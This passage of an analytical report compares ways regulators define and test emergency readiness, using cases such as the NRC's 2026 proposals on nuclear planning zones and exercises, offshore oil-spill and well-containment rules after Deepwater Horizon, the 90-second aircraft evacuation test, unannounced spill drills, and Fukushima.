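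Outside experts might not examine this link between design and planning. A rule published on 17 November 2026 excludes off-site preparedness from reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing panel on reactor safety, as unrelated or merely tangential to a facility's safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. The panel can still review the design, but if it leaves out the consequences for planning, it may miss an error that greatly affects the size of the zone even though it matters little for the reactor's approval.

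### The July 2026 proposal

The proposed rule would change both routes. The table gives the main changes to emergency preparedness.

| Subject | Present rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based route | Small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and certain non-power facilities | All reactors; existing plants could switch by amending their licences |
| Plume zone | About 10 miles for large reactors, case by case for some others | Generally about 2 to 10 miles; the site boundary for reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power; case-by-case analysis open to all |
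| Food and water | A 50-mile zone for large reactors | No fixed zone, but the plan must describe protective actions |
| Preoperational exercise | Within two years before licensing or scheduled fuel loading | Once, with no two-year limit; a new reactor may share an exercise with an existing plant on the same site |
| Backup for public alerts | A designated backup method | Depends on the alert system the state chooses |
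| Changes to the plan | The operator checks all changes for reduced effectiveness | It makes that check only for changes involving the most important standards |
| Evacuation time estimates | Population checks between ten-yearly censuses, with an update if the change is large enough | No required updates between censuses |

The NRC also wants to avoid duplicate exercises at sites where a reactor is already running. That is easy to defend if the new reactor has a similar plan and will call on the same county officials, because they already rehearse for the existing plant. Dropping the two-year limit is riskier. A reactor delayed by six years could start up with a shift crew and a county emergency manager who never took part in its exercise. Training and later drills might make up for that, but the exercise would be poor evidence of how well the people now in charge would respond. A rule could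 avoid most needless repetition by requiring a new exercise only when key staff, equipment or the plan had changed substantially.

Elsewhere the same proposal relies more on the exercise. Emergency facilities at the site would no longer count as "construction" that needs prior approval, and the NRC says the preoperational exercise would validate whether they work instead. That is sensible, since people find a command centre's faults when they try to run an emergency from it. The change also makes the age of the exercise more important, because a result from several years earlier is weak evidence about communications equipment that the operator has since replaced.

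The change to alert systems responds to new technology. Traditionally, a network of fixed sirens warns residents, and people drive set routes to warn them if the sirens fail. A federal system called IPAWS can now send a warning through mobile phones, radio, television and weather radio at once. The NRC argues that using several methods in parallel makes a designated backup unnecessary. That holds if the methods fail independently, but an earthquake or a long power cut could disable phone masts and many televisions at the same time. A resident asleep with the phone switched off may hear none of the warnings. It would be better to test how many residents the remaining channels reach after the most likely shared cause of failure than to count the channels.

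Under the proposal, the NRC would focus its scrutiny of plan changes on classification, notification, assessment and protective action, and on the staffing and facilities they need. An operator changing anything else, including exercises and training, would only have to confirm that it still met the requirements. But evaluators learn from exercises whether notification works, so an operator that makes its drills less demanding, even within the rules, also weakens the evidence that it meets the standards the NRC treats as essential. The proposal would also end the requirement for operators to have people outside the emergency programme review all of it, because the NRC considers that its own oversight already covers the same matter.

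Applicants would no longer submit a preliminary emergency plan with their application for a construction permit. The NRC found that many past submissions were little more than outlines with placeholders, so dropping them would lose little information. But a company that starts building before it has settled anything about emergencies is the most likely to discover a problem with the site after spending the money. Regulators could instead ask early for a short answer to one question, such as whether the road network could support the planned protective actions.

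The largest change for residents would be the smaller zone. A 2-mile radius encloses about 12.6 square miles, 4 percent of the area within 10 miles. The NRC bases the change on several decades of accident research, including a major study of severe accidents called SOARCA, and says this research shows that the 1978 analysis was conservative. Plans would also have to describe suitable action beyond the zone. For an existing plant, state, local and tribal authorities would have to agree to a new zone before the operator applied for it, so a county could block a reduction. Applicants for reactors below 300 megawatts, roughly a tenth the size of a large one, could use the smaller zone without extensive analysis. This avoids having applicants judge their own designs, but it relies on a general assumption about small reactors.

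The NRC also points to international standards, which recommend an inner zone of 3 to 5 kilometres around reactors above 1,000 megawatts for action before a significant release. The NRC compares only this inner zone, but Japan's guidelines combine an inner zone of similar size with a wider area out to about 30 kilometres. A small zone for immediate action is easier to justify when planners have also prepared for the area around it.

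The proposal appears not to have become a final rule yet. In October the NRC finalized a different rule under the same executive order. That rule, described in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors. The NRC called it the first major change to its reactor rules under the order.

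### Choosing between the two

A prescriptive rule is easy to check, even for outsiders. A resident who knows that the county should be notified within 15 minutes of an emergency declaration can read an exercise report and see whether it was. Applicants also know what to build, and the regulator does not have to negotiate with each of them.

Such rules go wrong when the reason for a number no longer applies. The operator's off-site command centre must normally be between 10 and 25 miles from the reactor, or closer if there is a backup in that range. With a 10-mile emergency planning zone, this keeps one centre outside the area that might be evacuated. For a small reactor whose zone ends at its fence, the same distance puts managers far from the plant for no clear benefit. An inspector could confirm compliance from a map without learning how well the company would respond to an emergency. The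 July proposal would instead measure the distance from the edge of the zone.

New designs do not necessarily need a wholly different kind of rule. The NRC observes that the planning standards contain no language specific to one technology and that the basic functions are similar across the facilities it licenses. A small reactor also needs someone to classify an accident and tell the authorities. The existing rules fit new designs poorly mainly because of their fixed distances and the detailed requirements of Appendix E, and the NRC could scale those without letting every applicant write its own objectives.

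Required results focus attention on whether the response works, and they let an operator use a cheaper or better method that the rule's writers had not thought of. They also require more of the regulator, which must judge whether the objectives are strict enough and the accident analysis is sound. The NRC may have trouble finding people for that work. FedScoop reports above-normal attrition and a budget plan to cut nearly 200 more posts, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those leaving were very senior and experienced. An agency short of experts can still check whether an operator meets a 15-minute limit, but it may have to take a complicated dose calculation largely on trust.

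The accident analysis is the weakest point of this approach, because a failure that engineers overlook will be missing from both the design and the emergency plan. If a rule waives the off-site plan on the basis of the analyst's best estimate, the public loses that protection when it would be most valuable, which is when the estimate is wrong.

A drafter can combine the two styles. Time limits suit steps such as declaring an emergency, where delay does harm in almost any design. The operator can choose its own equipment as long as it meets the limit in an exercise whose scenario it did not write. Planning distances can vary with the hazard, above a minimum that applies whatever the applicant's analysis shows. For a reactor with a very small projected dose, that minimum might be only a tested communication line to the county, a pre-agreed warning message and one joint rehearsal. These would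 cost far less than a 10-mile evacuation plan and give local responders something to build on if an accident was larger than the analysis predicted.

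## Writing the condition as equipment and capacity

A regulator can also define readiness by the equipment an operator must be able to call on. An inspector can count equipment more easily than judge whether a county would order an evacuation in time. American offshore drilling rules contain two such conditions. The first, Part 254 of the federal regulations on mineral resources, covers oil that has already escaped, and operators had to comply with it long before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The government added the second, on stopping the flow at the seabed, because of that disaster. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was the regulator in 2010, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over both conditions in 2011.

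### From a worst case to a number of skimmers

An operator begins its oil-spill response plan by calculating a worst-case discharge, the volume of oil it has to plan for, using the method in eCFR's *Related Requirements for Outer Continental Shelf Facilities*. For an exploratory well, this is the volume that could escape in one day from a blowout (an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas). The operator estimates it from what it knows about the reservoir, or from similar reservoirs in the area if it knows too little. For a production platform, the operator adds the contents of the tanks and flow lines, the leak from a broken pipeline and one day's flow from the most productive well. In both cases, the plan must also discuss how to respond if the well flows for 30 days.

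The operator then adds up the effective daily recovery capacity of its skimmers, the machines that lift floating oil off the water:

effective daily recovery capacity = hourly throughput × 24 × 0.20

The throughput is the manufacturer's rating. The 20 percent factor allows for darkness, waves, temperature, thick oil and oil that has mixed with water. A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counts for 4,800 barrels a day, and an operator with a worst-case discharge of 250,000 barrels a day would need 53 of them to match it under this formula.

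An operator can claim a factor higher than 20 percent if it has data from real spills or approved tests. BSEE can order a test if the operator has modified or repaired the equipment, or if the claimed capacity conflicts with other data. Operators must inspect the equipment every month and hold regular exercises, and BSEE runs some unannounced drills.

*How Much is Enough*, a paper by Caplis from within BSEE, traces this measure to officials' view that mechanical recovery was the backbone of any spill response. They therefore measured readiness by how much oil skimmers and pumps could handle in a day. The standard became, roughly, one barrel of capacity for every barrel that could spill.

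The formula suits a pump that always has oil to lift, but at sea oil spreads into a thin film, and a skimmer can recover only what its boom gathers. Suppose a vessel tows a boom 30 metres wide at 0.75 knots through a film a tenth of a millimetre thick. The boom gathers about 26 barrels an hour, or roughly 310 in 12 hours of daylight, although the skimmer may be rated at 4,800 barrels a day under the formula. A pump twice as powerful would double the rated capacity without recovering any more oil. BSEE has since published a calculator that accounts for the boom's speed and width, but the rule still uses the old formula.

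### What BP's plan promised

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. BP already had an approved plan for spills anywhere in the Gulf, the *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), which it had last revised less than ten months earlier.

BP had planned for a blowout with at least four times the daily flow of the one that happened. For an exploratory well like Macondo, it had assumed up to 250,000 barrels a day, according to Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010). The well released 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, according to *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A* from BOEM, the federal offshore leasing bureau. Some critics, including the environmental group EDF (2010), thought BP had planned for too small a spill. EDF compared BP's worst case of 177,400 barrels for sites more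 than 10 miles offshore with early government estimates that 548,000 to 1.12 million barrels had already spilled. But a worst-case discharge includes only one day of flow from the well, so EDF was comparing a daily figure with a running total.

BP's plan was wrong about the response. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, quoted the plan's assurance that equipment would arrive within hours in "sufficient quantities and recovery capacity to respond effectively", even to the worst case. The Washington Post reported in July 2010 that BP had claimed it could recover 491,721 barrels a day. That was nearly twice the flow in BP's own worst case and about eight times the actual flow.

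The well flowed for 87 days and released about 4.9 million barrels. In August 2010, federal scientists published an oil budget, an estimate of where the oil had gone. The last column shows each of their percentages multiplied by the total.

| What happened to the oil | Share | Barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Ships captured it directly from the well | 17% | 830,000 |
| Responders burned it on the surface | 5% | 245,000 |
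| Skimmers collected it | 3% | 147,000 |
| Chemical dispersants broke it into droplets | 8% | 390,000 |
| It dispersed naturally | 16% | 780,000 |
| It evaporated or dissolved | 25% | 1.2 million |
| It remained in the water, on shore or in sediment | 26% | 1.3 million |

A later revision doubled the share attributed to chemical dispersants but left skimming at about 3 percent, which means skimmers collected about 1,700 barrels a day, roughly a third of one percent of the capacity BP had claimed. That comparison is somewhat unfair because no skimmer could have collected the oil that evaporated or was piped to a ship, but skimmers collected only about 9 percent of the oil that responders skimmed, burned or left behind.

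BOEM counts more than 6,050 vessels and nearly 48,000 people in the response, so responders did not lack boats. A rule requiring twice as many skimmers would probably have made little difference.

Responders lacked a quick way to stop the flow. Staff of the National Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster, concluded that BP had "no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout" other than a relief well, a second well drilled to intercept and plug the first. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes that finding and adds that MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's efforts. In May, BP lowered a steel dome over the leak, but icy crystals of gas and water clogged it. Later that month, BP tried and failed to choke the well with heavy drilling mud. A cap that engineers had put together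 during the emergency stopped the flow on 15 July. The relief well permanently plugged Macondo on 19 September, five months after the blowout.

Each day the well stayed open, it released as much oil as the skimmers collected in a month, so the ability to close the well mattered more than the skimming capacity the rule had measured.

### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke had already described plans like BP's in *Mission Improbable* (1999), where he calls them fantasy documents. Organisations write them for disasters so rare or so large that nobody has much relevant experience, and the plans mainly serve to persuade other people, and sometimes the planners themselves, that the danger is under control. Planners often do this by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a bigger version of a familiar one. Clarke's examples include the oil-spill plans in Alaska before the tanker Exxon Valdez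 ran aground in 1989, and the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant.

The 2010 BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico largely fits this pattern. The Coast Guard review of the response noted that the American system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year, yet had deficiencies in planning for an uncontrolled release from a drilling operation. Planners had a great deal of experience with small spills to extrapolate from. BP's plan also listed seals and walruses among the animals at risk, though neither lives in the Gulf, and named a wildlife expert who had died years before.

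The National Commission noted that the plans of four other large oil companies were almost identical to BP's. The Response Group, the contractor that prepared BP's plan, also developed ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009). According to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, the Commission's final report found that neither industry nor government was prepared to contain a deepwater blowout.

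Inexperience explains only part of the failure, though. Nobody had capped a blowout under 1,500 metres of water, so Clarke's argument applies well to the work on the seabed, but it applies less well to skimming. By 2010, responders had decades of experience with large spills at sea, including the one from Mexico's Ixtoc I well, which flowed into the same gulf for more than nine months in 1979 and 1980. They knew that skimmers usually recover a small share of the oil. The formula allowed operators to claim far more than that record supported.

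It is also hard to show that BP wrote the plan to reassure anyone, since it needed an approved plan to operate. A company that bought a standard document to satisfy a formula could have ended up with the same references to walruses, and MMS approved the plan anyway.

The two faults need different remedies. Where a record exists, a regulator can require the operator to compare its claims with what happened in past spills. Where no record exists, someone has to test the equipment to create one, and until then the plan should state that the method is untested. A reviewer can learn a lot by asking when anyone last did what the plan describes, at a similar scale, and how it went.

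### Permits that waited for a cap

The Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in May 2010 and lifted the ban in October. On 8 November it issued operators a notice, NTL 2010-N10, covering wells that used a floating rig or a seabed blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. Operators had to submit information showing that they had access to equipment for containing a subsea blowout and were able to deploy it. The regulator assessed this information before issuing permits, so the notice worked as a hold point.

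Noble Energy received the first deepwater permit under the new requirements on 28 February 2011, more than four months after the ban ended. Noble had arranged to use containment equipment from Helix, an offshore contractor. Several of the largest oil companies had formed a second provider, the Marine Well Containment Company.

Within a year of the blowout, the industry had equipment on standby that nobody had when the blowout began. This is weaker evidence that a hold point changes behaviour than it appears, because the disaster had given the companies strong reasons of their own to act. They announced the Marine Well Containment Company in July 2010, before the notice. The notice probably did more to bring in smaller operators, which might otherwise have drilled without buying access to a cap.

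The central piece of equipment is the capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that a ship lowers onto a leaking well. For some time, the claim that it would work rested on engineering and contracts. In July 2012, BSEE had Shell and the Marine Well Containment Company test one in the Gulf. They took it out to sea, lowered it through nearly 7,000 feet of water, connected it to a simulated wellhead and put it under pressure.

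The drill was much better evidence than an inventory because it tested the ship, the crew and the connection as well as the stack. But the crew connected the stack to a clean, prepared fitting, whereas at Macondo engineers first had to remove damaged pipe from a well that was discharging oil and gas. A drill cannot safely reproduce those conditions, so regulators must rely partly on calculation to judge whether a cap would work on a live blowout.

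### The containment condition now in force

The notice only interpreted existing regulations. The government wrote the condition into the regulations in 2016 and amended it in 2019. According to the eCFR, an operator must now have its containment capabilities approved before BSEE will approve the drilling permit.

The operator assumes that oil and gas fill the well and that nothing inside restricts the flow. It then works out whether a cap could shut the well completely without forcing oil out through the surrounding seabed. If not, it must determine how it would bring the remaining flow up to ships at the surface. It also has to show that it can get and deploy the equipment it would need. The required equipment therefore depends on the design of the particular well, whereas the skimming formula gives a machine the same score wherever it works.

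For exploration in the Arctic, where help is far away and ice can close the sea, the rules go further. They also set deadlines.

| Subject | Floating rigs and seabed blowout preventers generally | Arctic exploration wells (equipment deadlines apply to mobile rigs) |
|---|---|---|
| Capping stack | Access and ability to deploy; no arrival time | On site within 24 hours of losing control of the well |
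| Equipment to capture the flow | Needed if a cap could only partly shut the well | On site within 7 days, with capacity for at least the worst-case discharge rate |
| Relief rig | No requirement in the containment section | Able to finish the job before the ice arrives, and within 45 days at most |
| Testing | Function test every quarter; pressure test about twice a year, before an independent third party | Also a monthly test of stacks in dry storage, and deployment exercises when the regulator orders them |

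The general rule's main weakness is that it sets no deadline for a cap to arrive. At Macondo's flow rate, a cap that arrived after ten days instead of one would let roughly another half a million barrels into the sea. BSEE can consider distance when it reviews an application, but an outsider cannot tell from the rule how soon the cap must arrive. Regulators can set a specific deadline, as they did in the Arctic rule.

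Operators may rely on equipment from a contractor or cooperative, which makes sense because a capping stack is expensive and a company may never need one. An operator must request a new review if its approved equipment goes out of service, but the rule does not specify whether a shared stack counts as out of service when another company has borrowed it for a blowout. A drafter who allows shared equipment should settle this by requiring either a second unit or a pause in the riskiest work while the first is away.

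### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

The disaster led to a new condition on containment, but the measure of recovery barely changed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining the volume of oil of your worst case discharge scenario* (1997) begins its method for platforms with the same instruction as the current text. In July 2025, BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) described part 254 as last substantially updated 28 years earlier and listed a planned revision. The text in force in August 2026 still had the 20 percent factor.

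The general containment condition also appears to be unchanged. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* reports that the government proposed relaxing parts of the well control rule in February 2026. The proposal targets revisions made in 2023, which did not amend the containment section.

Another item on the 2025 agenda poses a less obvious risk. The Interior Department planned to make every future regulation under the main offshore leasing law expire five years after taking effect unless the department extended it. If it adopts that policy and later reissues the containment condition, the condition could lapse because nobody renewed it. Major blowouts are rare, so five years without one would be weak evidence that operators no longer need a cap.

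The Arctic rules face the most direct change. In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) proposed revising them to reduce what it called unnecessary burdens. The proposal would make the standby relief rig optional, according to Alaska News' *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional* (2026). The bureaus argue that well-control technology has advanced since 2016, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Hart, *Interior Proposes Revisions to Streamline Arctic Offshore Drilling* (2026). Environmental groups reply that the changes would weaken the safeguards. The comment period closed on 5 October 2026, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

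The Marine Minerals Administration, formed in 2026 by merging BSEE and the leasing bureau, would now apply any new rule. Critics say the merger reverses a reform that followed the 2010 disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

The bureaus have a point about the rig, because a capping stack that arrives within a day would stop most of the oil long before a relief well could, and keeping a second rig nearby for a whole season is expensive. But the rig is a backup in case the cap fails, and BP's first attempts to contain its well in 2010 did fail. If a cap failed late in an Arctic summer with no rig nearby, the well might flow under the ice until spring. The present rule already lets an operator replace the rig with another method if it shows that the method could kill and permanently plug the well. Whether it would be safe to make the rig optional depends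 largely on whether operators would still have to prove that their alternative could do this.

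## Testing readiness by exercise

A regulator has to watch people use emergency equipment, such as a drilling company's well cap or a county's sirens, to learn whether they can use it in time. Before a nuclear plant runs at full power, American rules require a full-participation exercise, in which the operator and the state and local authorities respond together to a simulated accident while federal evaluators watch.

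The NRC's Appendix E requires the exercise to test as much of the emergency plans as is reasonably achievable without compelling the public to take part. Enough staff must take part to show they could handle the accident in the scenario. Because residents stay at home, evaluators can observe officials ordering an evacuation but cannot observe how one would be carried out.

### A nuclear exercise from start to finish

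Months before an exercise, the organisations involved agree on what each of them will demonstrate. They work from a common list, FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Assessment Areas, Sub-elements, and Demonstration Criteria*, which divides the off-site response into broad areas and sets a criterion for each specific function, such as estimating doses or alerting the public. FEMA and the state then settle the "extent of play", which records what people will do and what they will only describe. A county might send out two buses and explain how it would call the other forty. The results are hard to interpret without this agreement, because the exercise would not reveal a shortage of drivers for the forty buses the county only described.

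A small team writes the scenario, an hour-by-hour sequence of equipment faults, instrument readings, weather and radiation levels, and keeps it from the players. The operator must submit it to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise, so the company being tested usually supplies the scenario. Appendix E also requires scenarios whose events participants cannot anticipate from earlier drills. If every exercise ends with a large release at the same time of day, experienced players will start preparing for it beforehand.

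Operators must vary the simulated accident over an eight-year cycle. The cycle must include an attack on the plant, a very rapid escalation, and an accident with little or no release, in which the public needs no protection. Evaluators need the last scenario to see whether officials can decide against an evacuation, because evacuation itself injures people.

During an exercise, controllers feed the scenario to the players and keep it on course, while evaluators take notes and give no help. Different people should do these two jobs. BSEE's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020), a review of its oil-spill exercises, reports problems that arose when the roles were not kept separate. Some operators mistook evaluators for players, which delayed the exercise. In some large exercises, players asked the controllers so many questions about the scenario that the controllers departed from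 the script and confused their own colleagues. BSEE decided to stop combining the roles and to put the controllers under one chain of command.

Suppose a nuclear exercise begins at 8:00 with a leak in the cooling system, which the control-room crew handles on a simulator. When the readings cross a threshold, the crew declares an emergency and calls the county, which opens its operations centre. Monitoring teams drive to real road junctions, where controllers hand them invented radiation readings. At 11:00 the crew declares a General Emergency, and officials must choose which areas to evacuate, approve a warning and open a reception centre.

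Controllers sometimes have to stop the plant's staff from ending the simulated accident too early. If the crew restored cooling at 8:30, the county would have nothing to do for the rest of the day, so a controller may rule that the pump does not start. The exercise then tests the off-site response but is a weaker test of the crew's ability to end the accident. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) describes a change made partly for this reason. The NRC reduced full on-site exercises from every year to every two years and required drills in between, in which instructors may help and the staff may solve the problem.

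FEMA's current handbook, the *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023), uses three grades for the problems the agency's evaluators find off site. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 finding | A failure of performance that could lead FEMA to conclude that the authorities cannot adequately protect the public | Officials send evacuees into the path of the plume | Within 120 days, through a remedial exercise, drill or other action |
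| Level 2 finding | A failure of performance that would not by itself endanger public health and safety | A monitoring team records one reading in the wrong units | Usually by the next two-yearly exercise, or by a repeat on the same day |
| Plan issue | A fault in the plan or procedures rather than in how people carried them out | The call list gives an old number for a school district | A revision of the plan |

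FEMA used to call the most serious grade a "deficiency", and Appendix E still uses that word.

Appendix E requires a remedial exercise if the original exercise tested the plan so poorly that the NRC, consulting FEMA, cannot find reasonable assurance or cannot confirm that the operator's team has kept its key skills. State and local authorities need to take part only enough to show that they have corrected the fault, so a county doesn't have to repeat a full day's exercise because of one bad decision. But the participants now know which decision the evaluators will be watching, so the retest should use a different accident.

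### How old the result may be

The full-participation exercise must take place within two years before the NRC issues a licence to run above 5 percent power. Until May 1987 the limit was one year. In the Federal Register (1987), the NRC explained that six plants had needed exemptions of two weeks to eleven months in the previous two years. Utilities found it hard to predict when a plant would be ready. The 1984 court ruling had also given opponents a right to contest exercise results, and at Shoreham the litigation had continued past the one-year limit. Since 1984, operating plants had needed a full-participation exercise only every two years, and the NRC saw no safety reason to treat new plants differently.

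The NRC kept the one-year limit for the operator's staff. If the joint exercise took place more than a year before licensing, the operator has to test its on-site plan again. The NRC reasoned that companies hire many of their operating staff in the last 12 to 18 months before start-up, whereas police and emergency managers are in place long before and get practice from hurricanes and chemical spills.

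Nine of the 18 public comments opposed the change. An anti-nuclear group from the Seabrook area argued that emergency workers change jobs quickly. Others pointed out that equipment and procedures at a new plant change until the last minute, and that serious accidents tend to come early in a plant's life. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial operation for about three months. The NRC replied that two early accidents, Three Mile Island and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, were too few to establish a tendency, although two cases are also too few to rule one out.

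Nobody in the exchange quantified staff turnover, and commenters raised the same gap again when the NRC relaxed the on-site exercises in 1996. As a rough calculation, if each of five key officials has a one in five chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all five remain is about 33 percent after one year and 11 percent after two. Responding to hurricanes will have given their successors some relevant practice, but not in reading dose projections.

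Commissioner James Asselstine wanted to keep the one-year limit because most plants had met it easily and the NRC could exempt the rest. Under his approach, an applicant who needed an exemption would have to explain why an old result was still good evidence, an advantage the majority did not address. The two-year rule gives every applicant the extra time, even if a plant's local officials have all changed. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would remove the limit.

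### Emptying an aircraft in 90 seconds

Aircraft manufacturers can rehearse much more of the emergency. The 90-second evacuation test in section 25.803 of the American certification rules takes place in darkness with no more than half the exits in use, and nobody tells the participants which half. Bags and blankets litter the aisles. At least 40 percent of the passengers must be women, at least 35 percent must be over 50, and some carry dolls in place of babies. Anyone who has practised in the previous six months is excluded.

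Airbus put the A380, the largest passenger aircraft ever built, through this test in a Hamburg hangar in March 2006. The 853 passengers and 20 crew got out through 8 of the 16 exits in 78 seconds. One person broke a leg and about 30 others had minor injuries.

Critics of the test object that its passengers differ from those on a normal flight. They are volunteers in normal health who know they will have to get out, and none of them is a small child or uses a wheelchair. Nobody loses time looking for a relative or pulling a suitcase from an overhead bin. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who lost both legs in Iraq, has pressed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to account for passengers with disabilities, children and older people. In 2022 the FAA told Congress that the results of its own research on seat size were useful but not definitive, because the participants were all able-bodied adults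 under 60.

Critics are right that the 90-second test does not reliably predict how long a real evacuation will take. In January 2024 all 379 people escaped from a burning Japan Airlines A350 at Tokyo's Haneda airport, but it took many minutes, and the crew could use only three of the eight exits. A more realistic test would hurt more people, though. A volunteer was paralysed in a 1991 test of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and regulators are unlikely to send frail passengers down a slide in the dark for better data. The test is more useful for comparing cabins. If one cabin takes 78 seconds and another takes 95 under the same conditions, the second probably has a problem with its aisles, exits or crew procedures. The rule also lets a manufacturer replace the full demonstration with analysis and smaller tests, if the FAA accepts that they give equivalent data.

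### Drills without warning

Nuclear and aircraft staff usually know the date of their test, but American oil-spill regulators also hold unannounced exercises. In *Government-Initiated Unannounced Exercises (GIUE) under the Facility Response Plan (FRP) rule* (Anderson, Pasquerella and Swackhammer, 2009), three officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describe how the agency runs these exercises at oil storage sites.

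The exercise begins when an inspector arrives, tells the person in charge of a simulated spill of up to 2,100 gallons of oil into the water, and starts timing the response. If that person is on holiday, a deputy has to take over. The site should have floating barriers (booms) in the water within an hour and skimmers ready within two, though it need not pump anything. The exercise lasts no more than four hours, and the site pays for it.

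Some sites fail for ordinary reasons. Anderson and colleagues list cases in which a contractor named in the plan never arrived, staff could not find a copy of the plan, or the emergency telephone numbers were wrong. After an exercise in March 2012, the EPA found that one company could not carry out its plan and had not adequately trained its staff, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Special Topics in Environmental Management*.

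BSEE held 28 unannounced exercises offshore in 2018 and 2019. Eleven were full-scale, and seven of the 28 included a blowout that the operator had to cap or contain. In some exercises, members of the response team let the emergency call go to voicemail because they took the unfamiliar number for spam. During a simulated power cut, one operator could not work the seabed blowout preventer with its underwater robot because the robot had no independent power supply. Few people reading the plans would have spotted either fault. BSEE also postponed the equipment deployment in one exercise because of the weather, which was sensible for safety but left the equipment untested in conditions that might well occur in a real spill.

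None of the three agencies that run these drills appears to publish a pass rate. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 101/17* (2017), the Coast Guard, which tests ships and marine terminals, routinely reports to its parent department the number of exercises held and successfully completed. A published rate would need careful interpretation because the agencies do not choose sites at random. BSEE considers an operator's past performance and accidents, and EPA inspectors look for sites that have failed before or have never had an exercise.

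These drills also leave large gaps. The EPA normally simulates a small spill, so a pass is weak evidence about the worst case. The exercise guidelines limit each EPA region to 10 percent of its sites a year, so the average site is visited no more than once a decade. A site that passes is exempt for three years. When one ship passes, the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 471/23* (2023) extends credit to every other ship under the same plan for 36 months in that port area. This is reasonable if they all depend on the same contractor for booms and skimmers, but one ship's pass gives no information about the other crews.

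### What a pass proves

Suppose a response would fail in a fraction p of emergencies. If exercises are independent and as hard as real emergencies, the chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Exercises passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one exercise every two years |
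|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2 years |
| 3 | 63% | 6 years |
| 10 | 26% | 20 years |
| 59 | 5% | 118 years |

A response that failed 19 times in 20 would still pass a single exercise one time in 20, so one pass cannot rule out a response that bad at this level of confidence. Inspectors may have good reason to expect better, because they have also checked the equipment and watched earlier drills. But their confidence then comes mostly from that other evidence, so an applicant should not present one successful exercise as proof of reliability.

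Even the bounds in the table are optimistic, because exercises are seldom independent. If the same shift handles the same accident ten times, the ten passes provide little more evidence than one. Repetition also cannot make up for exercises that are all easier than a real accident. If a county passes 59 exercises, all on fine weekday mornings, the results show very little about how it would respond on a winter night.

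Measurements can provide more information from a small number of trials than pass or fail results alone. The A380's 78-second evacuation is better evidence than a bare pass because it was 12 seconds under the limit. A crew that declares an emergency in four minutes is more reassuring than one that takes 14 minutes and 50 seconds, although both meet the limit. An exercise report should therefore give the times as well as the grades. However, a single measurement does not show how much the time would vary between attempts.

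Exercises are much better at finding common faults than at proving that there are no rare ones. A fault that would show up in half of all exercises has an 87.5 percent chance of appearing at least once in three, and evaluators need to see it only once to know that it exists. BSEE learned from a single simulated power cut that the robot lacked its own power supply. Participants also get practice and meet the officials they would work with in an accident.

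A single exercise before licensing can reasonably serve as a screen for serious faults. In 1987 the NRC similarly described one purpose of the exercise as revealing whether a plan had fundamental flaws. A drafter who wants evidence of reliability has to get it elsewhere. Some parts of the response are easy enough to test often. A county that made one test call a week to its duty officer, at random times, would complete 59 tests in little more than a year, though it could not hold 59 full exercises in a century.

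### What happened at Fukushima

Japan had held regular nuclear drills for years before the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, and the national government held its annual exercise at that plant in October 2008. Two official inquiries, one appointed by the government and the other by the Diet, Japan's parliament, examined how the emergency arrangements performed during the accident.

National, prefectural and local officials were supposed to meet the operator's staff and coordinate protective action during the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident from an off-site centre in Okuma, about 5 kilometres from the plant. Japan had created such centres after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999. The earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and its emergency generator failed at first. Many of the officials expected there could not or did not arrive.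 The centre also had no filters to keep out radioactive material, although the interior ministry had called for them in 2009. As radiation levels rose, the staff abandoned it on 15 March and moved to the prefectural offices in Fukushima City.

Officials in Tokyo made the main evacuation decisions instead. They ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave on the first evening, then extended the order to 10 kilometres early the next morning and to 20 kilometres by that evening, about twice the distance for which the authorities had planned. The Diet's commission found that only about a fifth of residents in the towns around the plant knew of the accident when the government gave the 3-kilometre order. Some families moved several times as the zone grew.

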